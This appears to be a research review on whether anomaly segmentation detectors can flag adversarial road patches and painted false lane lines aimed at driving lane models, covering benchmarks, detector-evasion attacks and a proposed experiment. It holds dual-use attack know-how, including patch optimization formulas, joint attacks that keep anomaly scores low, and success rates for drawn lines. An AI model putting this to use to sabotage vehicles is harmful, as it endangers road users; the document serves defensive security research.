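The table shows results on SegmentMeIfYouCan from Mu and colleagues' comparison of July 2026, including their own detector, LARAD.

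| Detector | AP, RoadAnomaly21 | FPR95, RoadAnomaly21 | AP, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7% | 14.6% | 93.3% | 0.20% |
| RbA | 90.9% | 11.6% | 91.8% | 0.50% |
| OoDDINO with RbA | 85.6% | 7.7% | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| PixOOD | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.30% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9% | 4.9% | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

No detector scores best on every benchmark. Many published figures come from the few public validation images, where scores tend to be higher. Zheng and colleagues, for example, list RbA at 98.2% on RoadObstacle21.

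Several of the methods behind these results should make a detector less responsive to markings. Smooth masks absorb small irregularities, CLIP filters out patches that look like road, and separate thresholds suppress weak signals outside objects. LARAD also restricts its anomaly queries to places where the highest class probability is below 0.9, so a marking that the network labels as road with 95% probability never reaches them.

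Current detectors still react to unfamiliar texture. Mu and colleagues tried to remove this tendency in LARAD, but it still raises false alarms on a carriage and on distant mountains, which they attribute to textures and layouts missing from the training scenes. Adding training images with familiar objects in the wrong place raised its AP on RoadAnomaly only from 92.1% to 94.1%. Most of LARAD's accuracy therefore comes from other data, including conventional pasted objects, and that data is probably also the source of some of its sensitivity to unfamiliar texture.

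Even if newer detectors give markings lower scores, the markings may not be harder to detect, because the scores of ordinary road have fallen as well. Suppose an older detector gives a marking 0.24, and one in a thousand normal road pixels scores above 0.30. A newer detector gives the same marking 0.10, but one in a thousand normal road pixels scores above 0.04. If a carmaker accepts one false alarm per thousand normal road pixels, only the newer detector flags the marking. The published benchmark results do not show whether real detectors behave this way.

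## Measured responses to adversarial patterns and odd road surfaces

Nobody appears to have run an anomaly segmenter on road patches or stickers designed to attack a lane model, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments that share only part of that set-up. Some researchers attacked segmentation networks and looked for traces of the attack in the output. Others recorded a lane model's confidence as a car approached a dirty road patch, or ran lost-cargo detectors on cracked and wet roads without any attack.

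### Attacks that change every pixel

Lis and colleagues tested whether redrawing a scene from its labels exposes an attack. They used two published methods, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) and Houdini, which make small changes across the whole image until the segmentation network outputs a label map the attacker chose. To a person, the changed image still looks like an ordinary street. One kind of target map gave every pixel the same randomly chosen class, such as "sky", and the other shifted each predicted label by a fixed offset.

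The attack detector redraws the scene from the false labels, without using the anomaly map, and describes the photograph and the drawing by the direction and strength of their edges. A logistic regression then uses the distance between the two descriptions to classify the whole image as attacked or not. Lis and colleagues trained it on 80% of the validation images of Cityscapes and of BDD100K, another driving dataset, and tested it on the rest.

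The AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, was 98 to 100% on Cityscapes and 90 to 100% on BDD100K, although the generator had trained only on Cityscapes. An older check, which compares the labels a network gives to overlapping crops of an image, reached 90 to 100% in the same tests.

These figures depend on a label map that is wrong almost everywhere, which puts the drawing's edges in entirely different places from the photograph's. A dirty road patch probably leaves the label map nearly correct, so the drawing would show an ordinary street and the crops would show the patch as road. The test therefore shows that redrawing exposes a broken segmentation, but a patch aimed at a different network can work without breaking the segmentation.

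Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, used the network's uncertainty to detect attacks. They computed the entropy and two related measures for each pixel and averaged each measure over the image. Together with the average probability of each of the 19 Cityscapes classes, this gives 22 numbers per image. They trained some detectors only on clean images. They trained another, a logistic regression, on clean images and one weak attack, then tested it on different attacks.

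The simplest attack they tested is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the network's loss L:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extended the tests to more attacks and to transformer networks, which relate distant parts of an image directly.

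| Attack | What it does | Tested in 2023 | Tested in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, in one or several steps | Changes every pixel slightly | Yes | Yes |
| PGD, ALMA prox and DAG | Change the whole image in many steps | No | Yes |
| Stationary segmentation mask method | Adds one noise pattern that produces a chosen label map | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamic nearest neighbour method | Adds one noise pattern that removes a class, such as people | Yes | Yes |
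| Optimized patch | Replaces a rectangle of the image | Yes, inserted by computer | No |

Neither study included a printed patch. In the 2024 study, the average detection accuracy over all attacks and networks was 89.36%. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because Maag and colleagues took the best of 40 thresholds for each result, whereas a carmaker would have to fix the threshold in advance. Detection was weaker on the transformer networks, where the attacks also did less damage.

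The attacks most similar to the road problem are those in which Maag and colleagues used DAG to make a network label all cars, or all pedestrians, as road. Most of the label map stayed correct, yet on one of the networks the AUROC for detecting these class-deletion attacks was still between 80 and 100%. A network's uncertainty can therefore help reveal that it has wrongly labeled something as road. However, the noise covered the entire image and targeted the same network whose uncertainty the detector measured.

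Averaging over the image would also hide most flat markings. In the earlier three-class example, plain road had an entropy of 0.010 and a marking that the network read as road had 0.025. If that marking filled 8% of the image, it would raise the image average by 0.08 × 0.015, or 0.0012, which would be undetectable if the averages of clean images typically differ by 0.02. Lost cargo filling the same area, with an entropy of 1.02, would raise the average by 0.08. Scoring each pixel avoids this dilution, which is a reason to expect more from anomaly segmentation than from image-level detectors.

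Attacks can also lower uncertainty. After untargeted iterative FGSM, the network labelled the image with only a few classes and was often confident about large areas, so the average uncertainty fell below that of a clean image. A detector that has learned the normal range can detect an unusually low value, but lost-cargo detectors flag only high scores, so they would treat such a region as very normal.

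### Patches in segmentation networks

Maag and Fischer tested a patch that Nesti and colleagues had optimized in a 2022 study to work from many viewpoints. They ran it on two segmentation networks with Cityscapes images. Detection was weak on one network and better on the other, where the patch raised the share of misclassified pixels by 36 percentage points. Their detector therefore responded mainly to the damage the patch did. On the network that resisted the patch better, uncertainty rose especially along the patch's edges, which suggests that a sheet's visible outline may make it easier to detect. A dirty road patch has less distinct edges because its base colour matches the asphalt.

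Two surveys describe the strength of Nesti and colleagues' patches differently. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that a patch printed as a 1 by 2 m poster hid the target object. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) emphasizes that the patches did not easily corrupt segmentation models, although they reduced accuracy. Both may be right, since a patch can hide one object in one scene and still have little effect on average. The poster was an upright billboard, though, which a camera sees much more clearly than a sheet on the ground.

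An anomaly detector on a separate network raises a further question, because the attacker has optimized the patch for the lane model. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, measured how well patches carry over from one segmentation network to another. They made one patch for each of seven networks, using the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Each patch was 200 by 200 pixels, about 2% of the image, and sat in the centre. The training loss L covered only pixels that the network still labelled correctly, and each step changed the patch δ by

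δ ← δ + 0.005 · sign(∇L)

Shekhar and colleagues then put every patch, along with a patch of random noise, into the Cityscapes validation images and ran all seven networks on them. The table shows the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. The last column gives each network's lowest mIoU with any of the six patches made for the other networks.

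| Network | Random patch | Patch made for this network | Worst patch made for another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96% | 79.14% | 89.82% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19% | 73.16% | 86.13% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52% | 77.91% | 86.29% |
| ICNet | 65.55% | 62.04% | 65.38% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10% | 65.05% | 71.15% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44% | 29.91% | 68.44% |
| SegFormer | 81.18% | 44.91% | 80.97% |

A patch made for another network never lowered the mIoU by more than 0.23 percentage points compared with random noise. This held even among the three PIDNet versions, which share a design and differ mainly in size. A separate anomaly detector may therefore respond to a pattern optimized against a lane model as it would to any stain of similar size and contrast.

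An attacker who ignores the detector is unlikely to fool it by accident. However, the pattern's effect on the lane model does not help the detector, which has to identify the marking by its appearance alone.

However, mIoU counts only changes of label, so a patch could raise the anomaly scores of thousands of road pixels without affecting the table. The patches also faced the camera squarely at a fixed size, whereas a sheet on the road looks stretched and changes shape as the car approaches. Transfer between models seems to depend on the kind of marking, since in the lane-model tests described earlier, lines tuned on one lane model also worked on another. Unlike an optimized texture, a fake line resembles something that every lane model has learned to find.

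If the detector shares layers with the lane model, as in Tesla's combined network, the most relevant results in such a comparison are on the main diagonal, where each patch is tested on the network it was made for. These patches can change the output well beyond the area they cover. In Shekhar and colleagues' images, the patch for PIDNet-L caused the network to label a large region in the middle of the road, near the patch, as "sidewalk". The patch for SegFormer, a transformer network, caused it to label distant sky and vegetation as "building".

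In a more extreme example, from *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Kontár and Horváth, 2022), a patch of 2 by 2 pixels on the lamp of a parked car changed the class of 7,461 pixels. Kontár and Horváth also argue that patches cannot produce arbitrary label maps, but their proof wrongly assumes that a network needs a separate linear region, a range of inputs over which it behaves as a linear function, for each map. Even a purely linear network can assign different classes to different inputs, so the number of regions does not limit the number of maps. Even if the proof were correct, it would give little assurance that patches cannot hide a road marking, because that requires only a very simple map, with "road" everywhere.

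The tiny patch worked on the single image for which Kontár and Horváth had optimized it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) compares such patches with ones that must work in many situations. The study placed 2 m wide decals on vehicle roofs in aerial images to hide the vehicles from a small SegFormer. A decal optimized separately for each frame removed 48.4% of the vehicle pixels beneath it and 47.0% of those outside it. A single decal for all vehicles, altitudes and positions removed 34.1% beneath it but only 6.5% outside it.

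A dirty road patch falls between those two cases. It has to work on only one stretch of road, but across many frames and distances. If the aerial result carries over, the patch's effect on a shared network would reach somewhat beyond the patch itself, and an anomaly map might show disturbances on the clean asphalt next to it.

### The lane model's own uncertainty

Only one of these tests used a dirty road patch, and it examined the lane model instead of an anomaly segmenter. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) attacked OpenPilot with the patches of Sato and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study. OpenPilot's lane model outputs a confidence for each lane line. This confidence dropped sharply as the car approached the patch, and the drop coincided with the car's sideways drift. The confidence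 stayed fairly stable on clean road and under noise that did not affect the steering.

Low confidence in the lane lines did not protect the car. OpenPilot steered along an average of the left line, the right line and a directly predicted path, weighted by confidence. When confidence in the two lines fell, the predicted path gained weight, but the patch had bent that path too.

Jiao and colleagues therefore computed a more detailed measure of uncertainty for 192 points on the lane lines. The lane model already estimated the noise in its input, σ²_data. To this they added the disagreement between T = 20 runs with random parts of the network switched off:

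σ²_model = (1/T) · Σ (μₜ − μ̄)²

σ²_total = σ²_data + σ²_model

Here μₜ is the position of the point in run t and μ̄ is the average over all runs. Both kinds of uncertainty rose near the patch. They also rose with distance from the car, even in ordinary driving, so a fixed threshold would have to account for distance.

When confidence fell below a threshold, the system relied on cautious estimates of the lane edges, reused the most confident output of the last 0.35 seconds and braked. In simulator tests with patches at three distances and different shares of changeable pixels, this reduced the car's drift from 0.8 to 1.2 m to between 0.1 and 0.4 m. The warning signal must have come early enough to be useful in these runs.

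It is much less clear how often the signal would occur without an attack. Jiao and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, and their clean test drives cover little of the variety of real roads. Worn lines, glare or real repairs might also lower the confidence. Sato and colleagues cite nine sources that list roads with dirty patches among the conditions driving systems do not handle, which suggests harmless patches already cause trouble.

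This evidence also does not apply directly to anomaly segmentation. The lane model reacted strongly because the attacker had optimized the patch against it, and that reason does not apply to a separate network. The lane model's confidence is still a useful baseline, since OpenPilot already computes it. An anomaly segmenter has to find patches that this signal misses, or cause fewer false alarms, to be worth its extra computing time.

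*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a detector built specifically to separate fake lanes from real ones. Its detection rates were strong against patches that created a fake lane, and fell only slightly when the attacker accounted for the detector. Patches of a fixed, generally larger size were harder for the attacker to hide, perhaps because they are more noticeable anomalies. This supports the idea that larger patches put the attacker at a disadvantage, but the evidence comes from a detector designed to look for fake lanes.

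### Odd surfaces without an attacker

If a patch is only texture to a separate detector, the detector's behaviour on unusual but harmless surfaces is the best available guide to how it will respond to the patch. Chan and colleagues divided RoadObstacle21 into scenes by road surface and calculated the AP for each. The scenes include a cracked road in a snowy landscape, wet, dark asphalt covered in leaves, and sun reflections on a wet road.

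| Surface | Images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance | Drawing from labels | Road inpainting | SynBoost | Maximized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray asphalt | 66 | 43.4% | 84.7% | 66.6% | 93.5% | 81.2% | 94.8% |
| Bricks | 39 | 32.7% | 83.6% | 12.1% | 93.5% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| Gravel | 33 | 39.5% | 65.8% | 77.0% | 88.4% | 84.7% | 98.6% |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8% | 61.2% | 23.7% | 83.1% | 53.8% | 64.3% |
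| Dark asphalt with leaves | 47 | 69.3% | 46.7% | 42.0% | 77.0% | 89.3% | 96.9% |
| Sun reflection | 72 | 2.1% | 13.9% | 34.4% | 29.4% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| Cracked road | 40 | 11.7% | 25.9% | 48.2% | 21.0% | 46.1% | 77.1% |

Road inpainting scored 93.5% on gray asphalt but only 21.0% on cracked road. Cracks are irregular, so the redrawn road leaves them out or puts them elsewhere. Inpainting did well on bricks and gravel, where the whole surface has the same texture and the network can copy it from the surroundings. Chan and colleagues say that cracks and leaves may trigger false positives, and that gravel or a wet surface may look unfamiliar enough for a detector to mistake it for an anomaly. They tested night scenes and snowstorms separately, and inpainting had the highest AP of all methods on both, at 51.2% and 55.3%.

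A dirty road patch is irregular like a crack, so inpainting would probably flag at least some of it if the patch is small enough to redraw from clean road. For the same reason, inpainting would also flag ordinary cracks. Drawing from labels did better than inpainting on the cracked road, although its AP over the whole dataset is lower. This fits the suspicion that the comparison network used with drawing from labels learned to ignore asphalt texture, which would make it less likely to notice a patch.

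Reflections may be the closest natural counterpart to a dirty road patch, since both are bright, flat, irregular areas on darker asphalt. No method had an AP above 43.2% in scenes with reflections. The detectors could be flagging bright areas, or glare could be making the obstacles hard to see. We cannot tell which from the table, because AP combines false alarms and missed obstacles.

The scenes also differ in their obstacles and viewing distances, which may explain part of the gap between two surfaces, and each scene has only 30 to 72 images. To measure a detector's response to the surface itself, a researcher would have to record its scores on the road pixels alone, which does not require any obstacles.

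All of these detectors date from 2021 or earlier. Maximized entropy, the best overall, was also the least affected by cracks, and newer detectors are probably affected even less.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would compare four surfaces at the same place on the same road:

- **Clean road.** The researchers cut out the road area and paste it back unchanged, so that any traces of editing are present here too.
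- **An ordinary repair.** This is a photograph of a real stained repair, with the same outline as the adversarial patch.
- **A random patch of equal contrast.** It resembles the optimized patch in brightness and coarseness but has no effect on the steering.
- **An optimized patch.** Researchers would make it with the method of Sato and colleagues and check that it actually steers the lane model.

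The random patch needs the most care, because the camera blurs fine pixel noise into an even grey at a distance, while large stains remain visible. A better method than pixel noise is to split the optimized pattern into waves of different lengths with a Fourier transform, then shift each wave by a random amount while keeping its strength. This preserves the contrast at every scale but destroys the arrangement of light and dark areas. The researchers would then adjust the brightness to meet the same limits as the optimized patch and confirm that the lane model steers normally over the result.

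The 40 road clips of Sato and colleagues would be a natural start, with new patches optimized for the current openpilot. The detectors should include one from each family: logit scores, feature density, outlier exposure, inpainting, object masks and foundation models. They should also range from old to new. On the 60 images of RoadAnomaly, SynBoost has an AP of 41.8% and OoDDINO one of 95.2%, according to *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models*. Testing both would show whether better lost-cargo detectors respond less to markings. The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* would be easy to add because it needs no further training. The baseline would be openpilot's lane confidence.

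For each detector, the researchers would set the threshold on separate clean footage, for example so that it flags one in a thousand road pixels. Then they would measure the share f of pixels that the detector flags inside the patch outline, and compute two differences for each road:

texture effect = f(random) − f(clean)

optimization effect = f(optimized) − f(random)

Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of the clean area, 4% of the repair, 35% of the random patch and 37% of the optimized patch. The texture effect is 34.9 percentage points and the optimization effect only 2, so the detector treats the attack as an odd texture. It would still be useful, because it accepts the repair. If it flagged 35% of the repair as well, a car could not use the alarm. The main combinations are:

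| Repair | Random patch | Optimized patch | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | The detector ignores flat markings |
| Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | It reacts to any unusual surface and would raise too many alarms |
| Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged | It reacts to odd texture but accepts familiar repairs |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | It reacts to something that the optimization produces |
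| Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged | The optimization happens to hide the patch from this detector too |

Consecutive frames look almost alike, so each road counts as one independent sample, and 40 roads give only rough estimates. If a detector flagged 4 of 40 repairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. If it flagged 40 of 400, the range would narrow to about 7% to 13%. Photographs of real repairs are easy to collect, so the researchers could add many more of them than of optimized patches.

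Sato and Chen consider drawn lines a more severe vulnerability than dirty road patches, so drawn lines deserve a separate comparison, with real lane lines of the same width and brightness as the control. To flag only the false line, a detector would have to recognize that it is in the wrong place, which none of the scores discussed so far measures directly.

All of this could be done on recorded video before anyone prints a sheet. The researchers would then lay the four surfaces on a closed road and photograph them from 40 m down to 5 m, in dry and wet conditions. If the surfaces ranked differently in the edited and real images, the detectors would have been responding partly to the editing.

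## Markings optimized to keep the anomaly score low

The patches in the experiment just described were optimized only against the lane model. An adaptive attacker, who also knows the anomaly detector, would look for a pattern that fools the lane model and keeps the anomaly score low. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes such an attack as necessary for testing any proposed defense. Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on a lane model and an anomaly segmenter together. Researchers have attacked many other detectors this way, and most of those detectors failed.

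### Two goals at once

Let δ be a pattern on the road, D(δ) the distance it moves the car sideways within 2.5 seconds, and A(δ) the anomaly score of the marking. If the detector's threshold is θ, the attacker's problem is

maximize D(δ) subject to A(δ) ≤ θ and δ ∈ Δ

where Δ contains the patterns that obey the other rules, such as staying darker than the real lane lines. How A combines the scores of thousands of pixels depends on the alarm. If a single pixel above θ triggers it, A is the highest score anywhere in the marking. If the alarm needs a large flagged region, the attacker can afford some high-scoring pixels.

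In practice, attackers replace D with something easier to optimize. Sato and Chen use the average horizontal position of all detected lane lines, weighted by their probabilities, because it can be computed for every type of lane model. Two equally probable lines at 0.3 and 0.7 of the image width have an average of 0.5, the centre of the image. If a pattern shifts the second line to 0.8, the average rises to 0.55 and the car should steer to the right.

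Suppose an attacker has three candidate patterns, with these invented values:

| Pattern | Sideways drift in 2.5 seconds | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.30 m | 0.42 |
| Medium | 0.90 m | 0.22 |
| Faint | 0.40 m | 0.06 |

A threshold of 0.25 rules out the strong pattern. If the attacker switches to the medium one, the car drifts 0.40 m less, but still more than the 0.735 m that takes it out of a highway lane. A threshold of 0.15 leaves only the faint pattern, which can't move the car out of a highway lane but can move it out of a lane on a local road, where 0.285 m is enough. A threshold of 0.05 rules out all three patterns. However, harmless repairs have anomaly scores too. If half of them score above 0.05, the car raises a false alarm at about every second repair.

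An attacker could also find patterns between these three, for example one with a drift of 0.78 m and a score of 0.14, which is below the threshold of 0.15. The detector protects a highway only if no permitted pattern with a score up to θ moves the car by 0.735 m or more. Nobody can check every pattern, so a failed attack is only weak evidence of protection. The attacker can probably use a somewhat weaker pattern and still succeed, since the patches that Sato and colleagues simulated took about 0.9 seconds on average to succeed, and 2.5 seconds would have been fast enough.

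*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains how a poor search can miss an attack that would succeed. The usual method combines both goals into one number, which for the road would be D − λ·A, and looks for the pattern with the highest value. In the example, λ = 1 selects the strong pattern, which the detector catches, and λ = 5 selects the faint pattern, which can't push a car out of a highway lane. Only values between 2 and about 3.1 select the medium pattern, so a carmaker who tried 1 and 5 would wrongly conclude that the detector stops the attack. Bryniarski and colleagues call this failure perturbation waste, because the search uses its permitted changes on a goal it has already reached. Their method works on whichever goal is still unmet.

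They also propose a fair measure of attack success, which is the share of attacks that mislead the model and escape the detector when its threshold is set to give a fixed false positive rate. If that rate weren't fixed, a developer could make any detector look safe by lowering its threshold until it flagged nearly everything. For a road, the measure would be the share of scenarios in which the car leaves its lane without an alarm, at a threshold that flags, for example, one in a thousand normal road pixels.

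### Detectors that gave way

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four previously unbroken detectors meant to protect image classifiers. In every case, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and the detector did worse than random guessing. One of the four, the Honeypot defense, plants weaknesses in the classifier during training so that attackers produce changes that are easy to recognize. Its developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded, but the joint attack succeeded 100% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%, and 93% of the time at a rate of 50%. A simple one-step attack that ignored the detector was almost perfectly detectable, with an AUROC of 0.994.

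Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already defeated ten detectors from seven papers. They measured how much more an attacker had to change an image once a detector was in place. The three results below come from their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| What the detector uses | Images | Change needed without the detector | Change needed with it |
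|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for manipulated images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| The density of the classifier's features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

The detector in the last row resembles the feature-density scores used for lost cargo. Its result is the most encouraging for the defender, because at 3.81 people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digits. On CIFAR-10, though, the same detector failed even without a joint attack, because 80% of the manipulated images had a higher density than the originals. Road photographs are more like CIFAR-10 images than like white digits on black. If a detector did make the attack harder on a road, the attacker would have to accept a more visible patch or a smaller drift.

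*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors of unfamiliar images, rather than of manipulated images like the ten above. These detectors use several of the same scores as anomaly segmentation. They had learned CIFAR-10 as normal and had to flag images from eight other datasets, including digits, flowers and places, as unfamiliar. The attack changed each colour value of the unfamiliar images by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range, to make them score as familiar.

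| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, unfamiliar images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.975 | 0.172 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.495 |
| Network trained to tell normal from generated features | 0.971 | 0.425 |
| Earlier hardened detector (ALOE, softmax score) | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues' hardened detector | 0.943 | 0.862 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, so the softmax score mostly ranked the attacked images as more normal than real CIFAR-10 photographs. The Mahalanobis distance performed better but still became useless. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced ALOE, had also found that leading detectors "fail catastrophically" under attack.

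Factory inspection and medical imaging have the closest counterpart to anomaly segmentation, called anomaly localization, which also gives every pixel a score. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, define an attack on it as a small change η to the image that solves

maximize Σ Yᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ(x + η), with no value of η above ε

Here M is the map of anomaly scores, and Y is +1 for normal pixels and −1 for anomalous ones. The attack therefore raises the scores of normal pixels and lowers those of anomalies. It reduced the AUROC of ten earlier methods, averaged over eight datasets, from 91–98% to 4–14%. One of the ten, ReContrast, fell from 95.9% to 6.7%. Much like the detectors that redraw the road, it relies on rebuilding normal images well and anomalies badly.

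These figures exaggerate the danger to a road detector in one respect. Someone hiding a marking only has to lower the scores on the marking, while Nafez and colleagues changed both anomalous and normal pixels. Attacking both can lower the AUROC much further. In tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.495 when they attacked only the unfamiliar images and 0.000 when they also attacked the normal ones.

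The attacks also altered every pixel of a digital image by an invisible amount. A dirty road patch can change its pixels far more, but only within its own outline and while staying inconspicuous. It has to change the car's path as well as keep the anomaly score low, whereas the attacks on unfamiliar images and on anomaly localization had only one goal.

An attacker hiding a road marking has one advantage, because the label they want the network to predict, "road", is correct and is one of the most common classes in street scenes. In a segmentation example in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), an attack that pushed the whole image towards the most common class, usually "background", lowered the uncertainty at every pixel. An attack that forced a wrong label did not lower it nearly as much.

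### Weak attacks and false confidence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defenses and defeated all of them, although nearly all of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single attack worked on every defense, and they conclude that such tests cannot be automated. A carmaker therefore could not show that a detector is safe by running a standard attack program against it.

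Results also depend on which model the attack targets. Azizmalayeri and colleagues examined OSAD, a hardened detector whose developers had attacked only the classifier behind it. The detector's AUROC was 0.81 under that attack but fell to 0.54 when the detector itself was attacked. A test with dirty road patches optimized only against the lane model would have the same weakness, because it would not show whether the detector notices attackers who know about it.

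Many of the anomaly scores come from segmentation networks, which have also appeared more robust than they are. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) ran ten attacks on 22 models trained to resist manipulation and kept the most damaging result for each image. The table shows the average overlap between predicted and true regions for one network design on Cityscapes. DDC-AT is a published training method meant to make the network robust.

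| Attack | Normal training | DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 49.6% |
| DAG, small steps | 5.5% | 45.3% |
| DAG, larger steps | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Strongest single attack | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Most damaging of ten | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DDC-AT is an excellent defense against DAG with small steps but worthless against the strongest attack. Lis and colleagues also tested their redrawing method on two attacks, one of which was DAG, although they attacked ordinary networks, on which DAG works well.

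Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects are easier to attack than large ones. In one example, the attacks completely erased small birds from the label map but left part of a large bird. If this carries over to anomaly scores, a narrow sticker would be easier to hide than a patch 36 m long.

### Obstacles for the attacker

Lis and colleagues' check for attacked images compares edges without using a neural network. They argue that this step is much harder to attack because it is not differentiable, so an optimizer has no gradient to follow. They did not test this claim, since DAG and Houdini both target the segmentation network and do not account for the check.

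There are good reasons to doubt that a non-differentiable comparison protects the check for attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues describe how attackers can approximate a non-differentiable step with a smooth one, or use search methods that need only the system's output. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) found that models from earlier work obscured their gradients but were not robust. A road attacker may not even need to attack the comparison. If the network labels the marking as road, the redrawn scene shows road in the same place, and most of the edges match. The claim also covers only the check for attacked images. The map that reveals lost cargo comes from the discrepancy network, an ordinary neural network with gradients.

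Keeping the detector secret helps more, but an attacker can still train a similar detector and hope that markings optimized against it also fool the real one. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of a detector on separate halves of the MNIST data and attacked one of them. The manipulated images also fooled the other copy 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes were 28% larger. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, however, tested their detector with attacks made against seven others, and its AUROC never fell below 0.91 on attacked unfamiliar images. But they had hardened their detector, and the attacks used only a single step.

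The evidence from driving is just as divided. In the segmentation tests by Shekhar and colleagues, patches made for one network had almost no effect on the others. Dirty road patches transferred between the lane models of Sato and Chen in 48% to 95% of scenarios, depending on the pair of models, although the cars sometimes strayed without an attack too. Sato and Chen consider hiding a model's weights a partial protection. In their tests, patches meant to push the car to a chosen side succeeded in 48% to 78% of scenarios with full access to the lane model and in 25% to 53% without it. Sato and Chen suspect that the rules on colour and area make the search too difficult when the attacker can only observe the output. A limit on the anomaly score would add another rule. However, every car sold contains a copy of the detector, which an attacker could extract in the same way as the lane model.

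Printing, lighting and viewing angle also limit what an attacker can do. Sato and colleagues report that their patches keep working under different lighting and from different angles, but they measured only the effect on steering. A hidden patch would also have to keep its anomaly score low under all these conditions. This is harder in one way, because the steering effect builds up over many frames and can survive a few weak ones, while a single frame above the threshold might raise the alarm. At 20 frames per second, a car records 50 frames in 2.5 seconds. If the score had a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold in each frame, independently of the others, the car would detect the patch in 64% of cases. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, and a car that reacts to single frames would also have more false alarms.

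An optimizer can account for such variation by averaging over many simulated conditions, but this can make the marking less effective. In the aerial decal study, a single design for all situations hid fewer vehicle pixels than designs made for one frame each.

In the closest test on lane detection, the fake-lane detector in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* lost little performance when the attacker took it into account. A lost-cargo detector might not hold up as well, but the test shows that a joint attack on the lane detector and its defence can fail when the marking has to have a very specific effect.

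### A plain false line

An attacker can avoid all these difficulties by painting an ordinary lane line in the wrong place. Detectors learn lane lines as normal road, so a false line in the same white paint gets a low anomaly score without any optimization against the detector.

A better detector would not fix this. Suppose false lines look just like real ones, so that their scores s follow the same distribution. Then for every threshold θ

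P(s > θ | false line) = P(s > θ | real line)

If false lines look the same as real ones, a detector that flags 95% of the false lines also flags 95% of the real ones, and its AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5. Training it on false lines as anomalies would teach it to flag real lines too. In the invented example, a plain line with a drift of 0.80 m and a score of 0.03 would get past even the threshold of 0.05, at which the detector flagged all three patterns but also half of the repairs.

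The protection the detector adds therefore depends on how well plain lines work. The table shows how often the attacks of Sato and Chen pushed the car more than 0.735 m to the chosen side within 2.5 seconds.

| Lane model | Patch, full access to the model | Patch, output only | Drawn line, output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| SCNN | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 75% | 50% | 83% |
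| PolyLaneNet | 48% | 25% | 30% |

Sato and Chen searched for the best position and width of each line, but the line itself contains no pattern for a detector to find. Their lines did better than patches made with the same access to the model on all four models, and better than patches made with full access on LaneATT and UltraFast. A detector that caught every dirty road patch would hardly hinder an attacker targeting those two models, who could draw lines instead. It would have been more useful for the OpenPilot version that Sato and colleagues attacked, where drawn lines worked much less often than patches.

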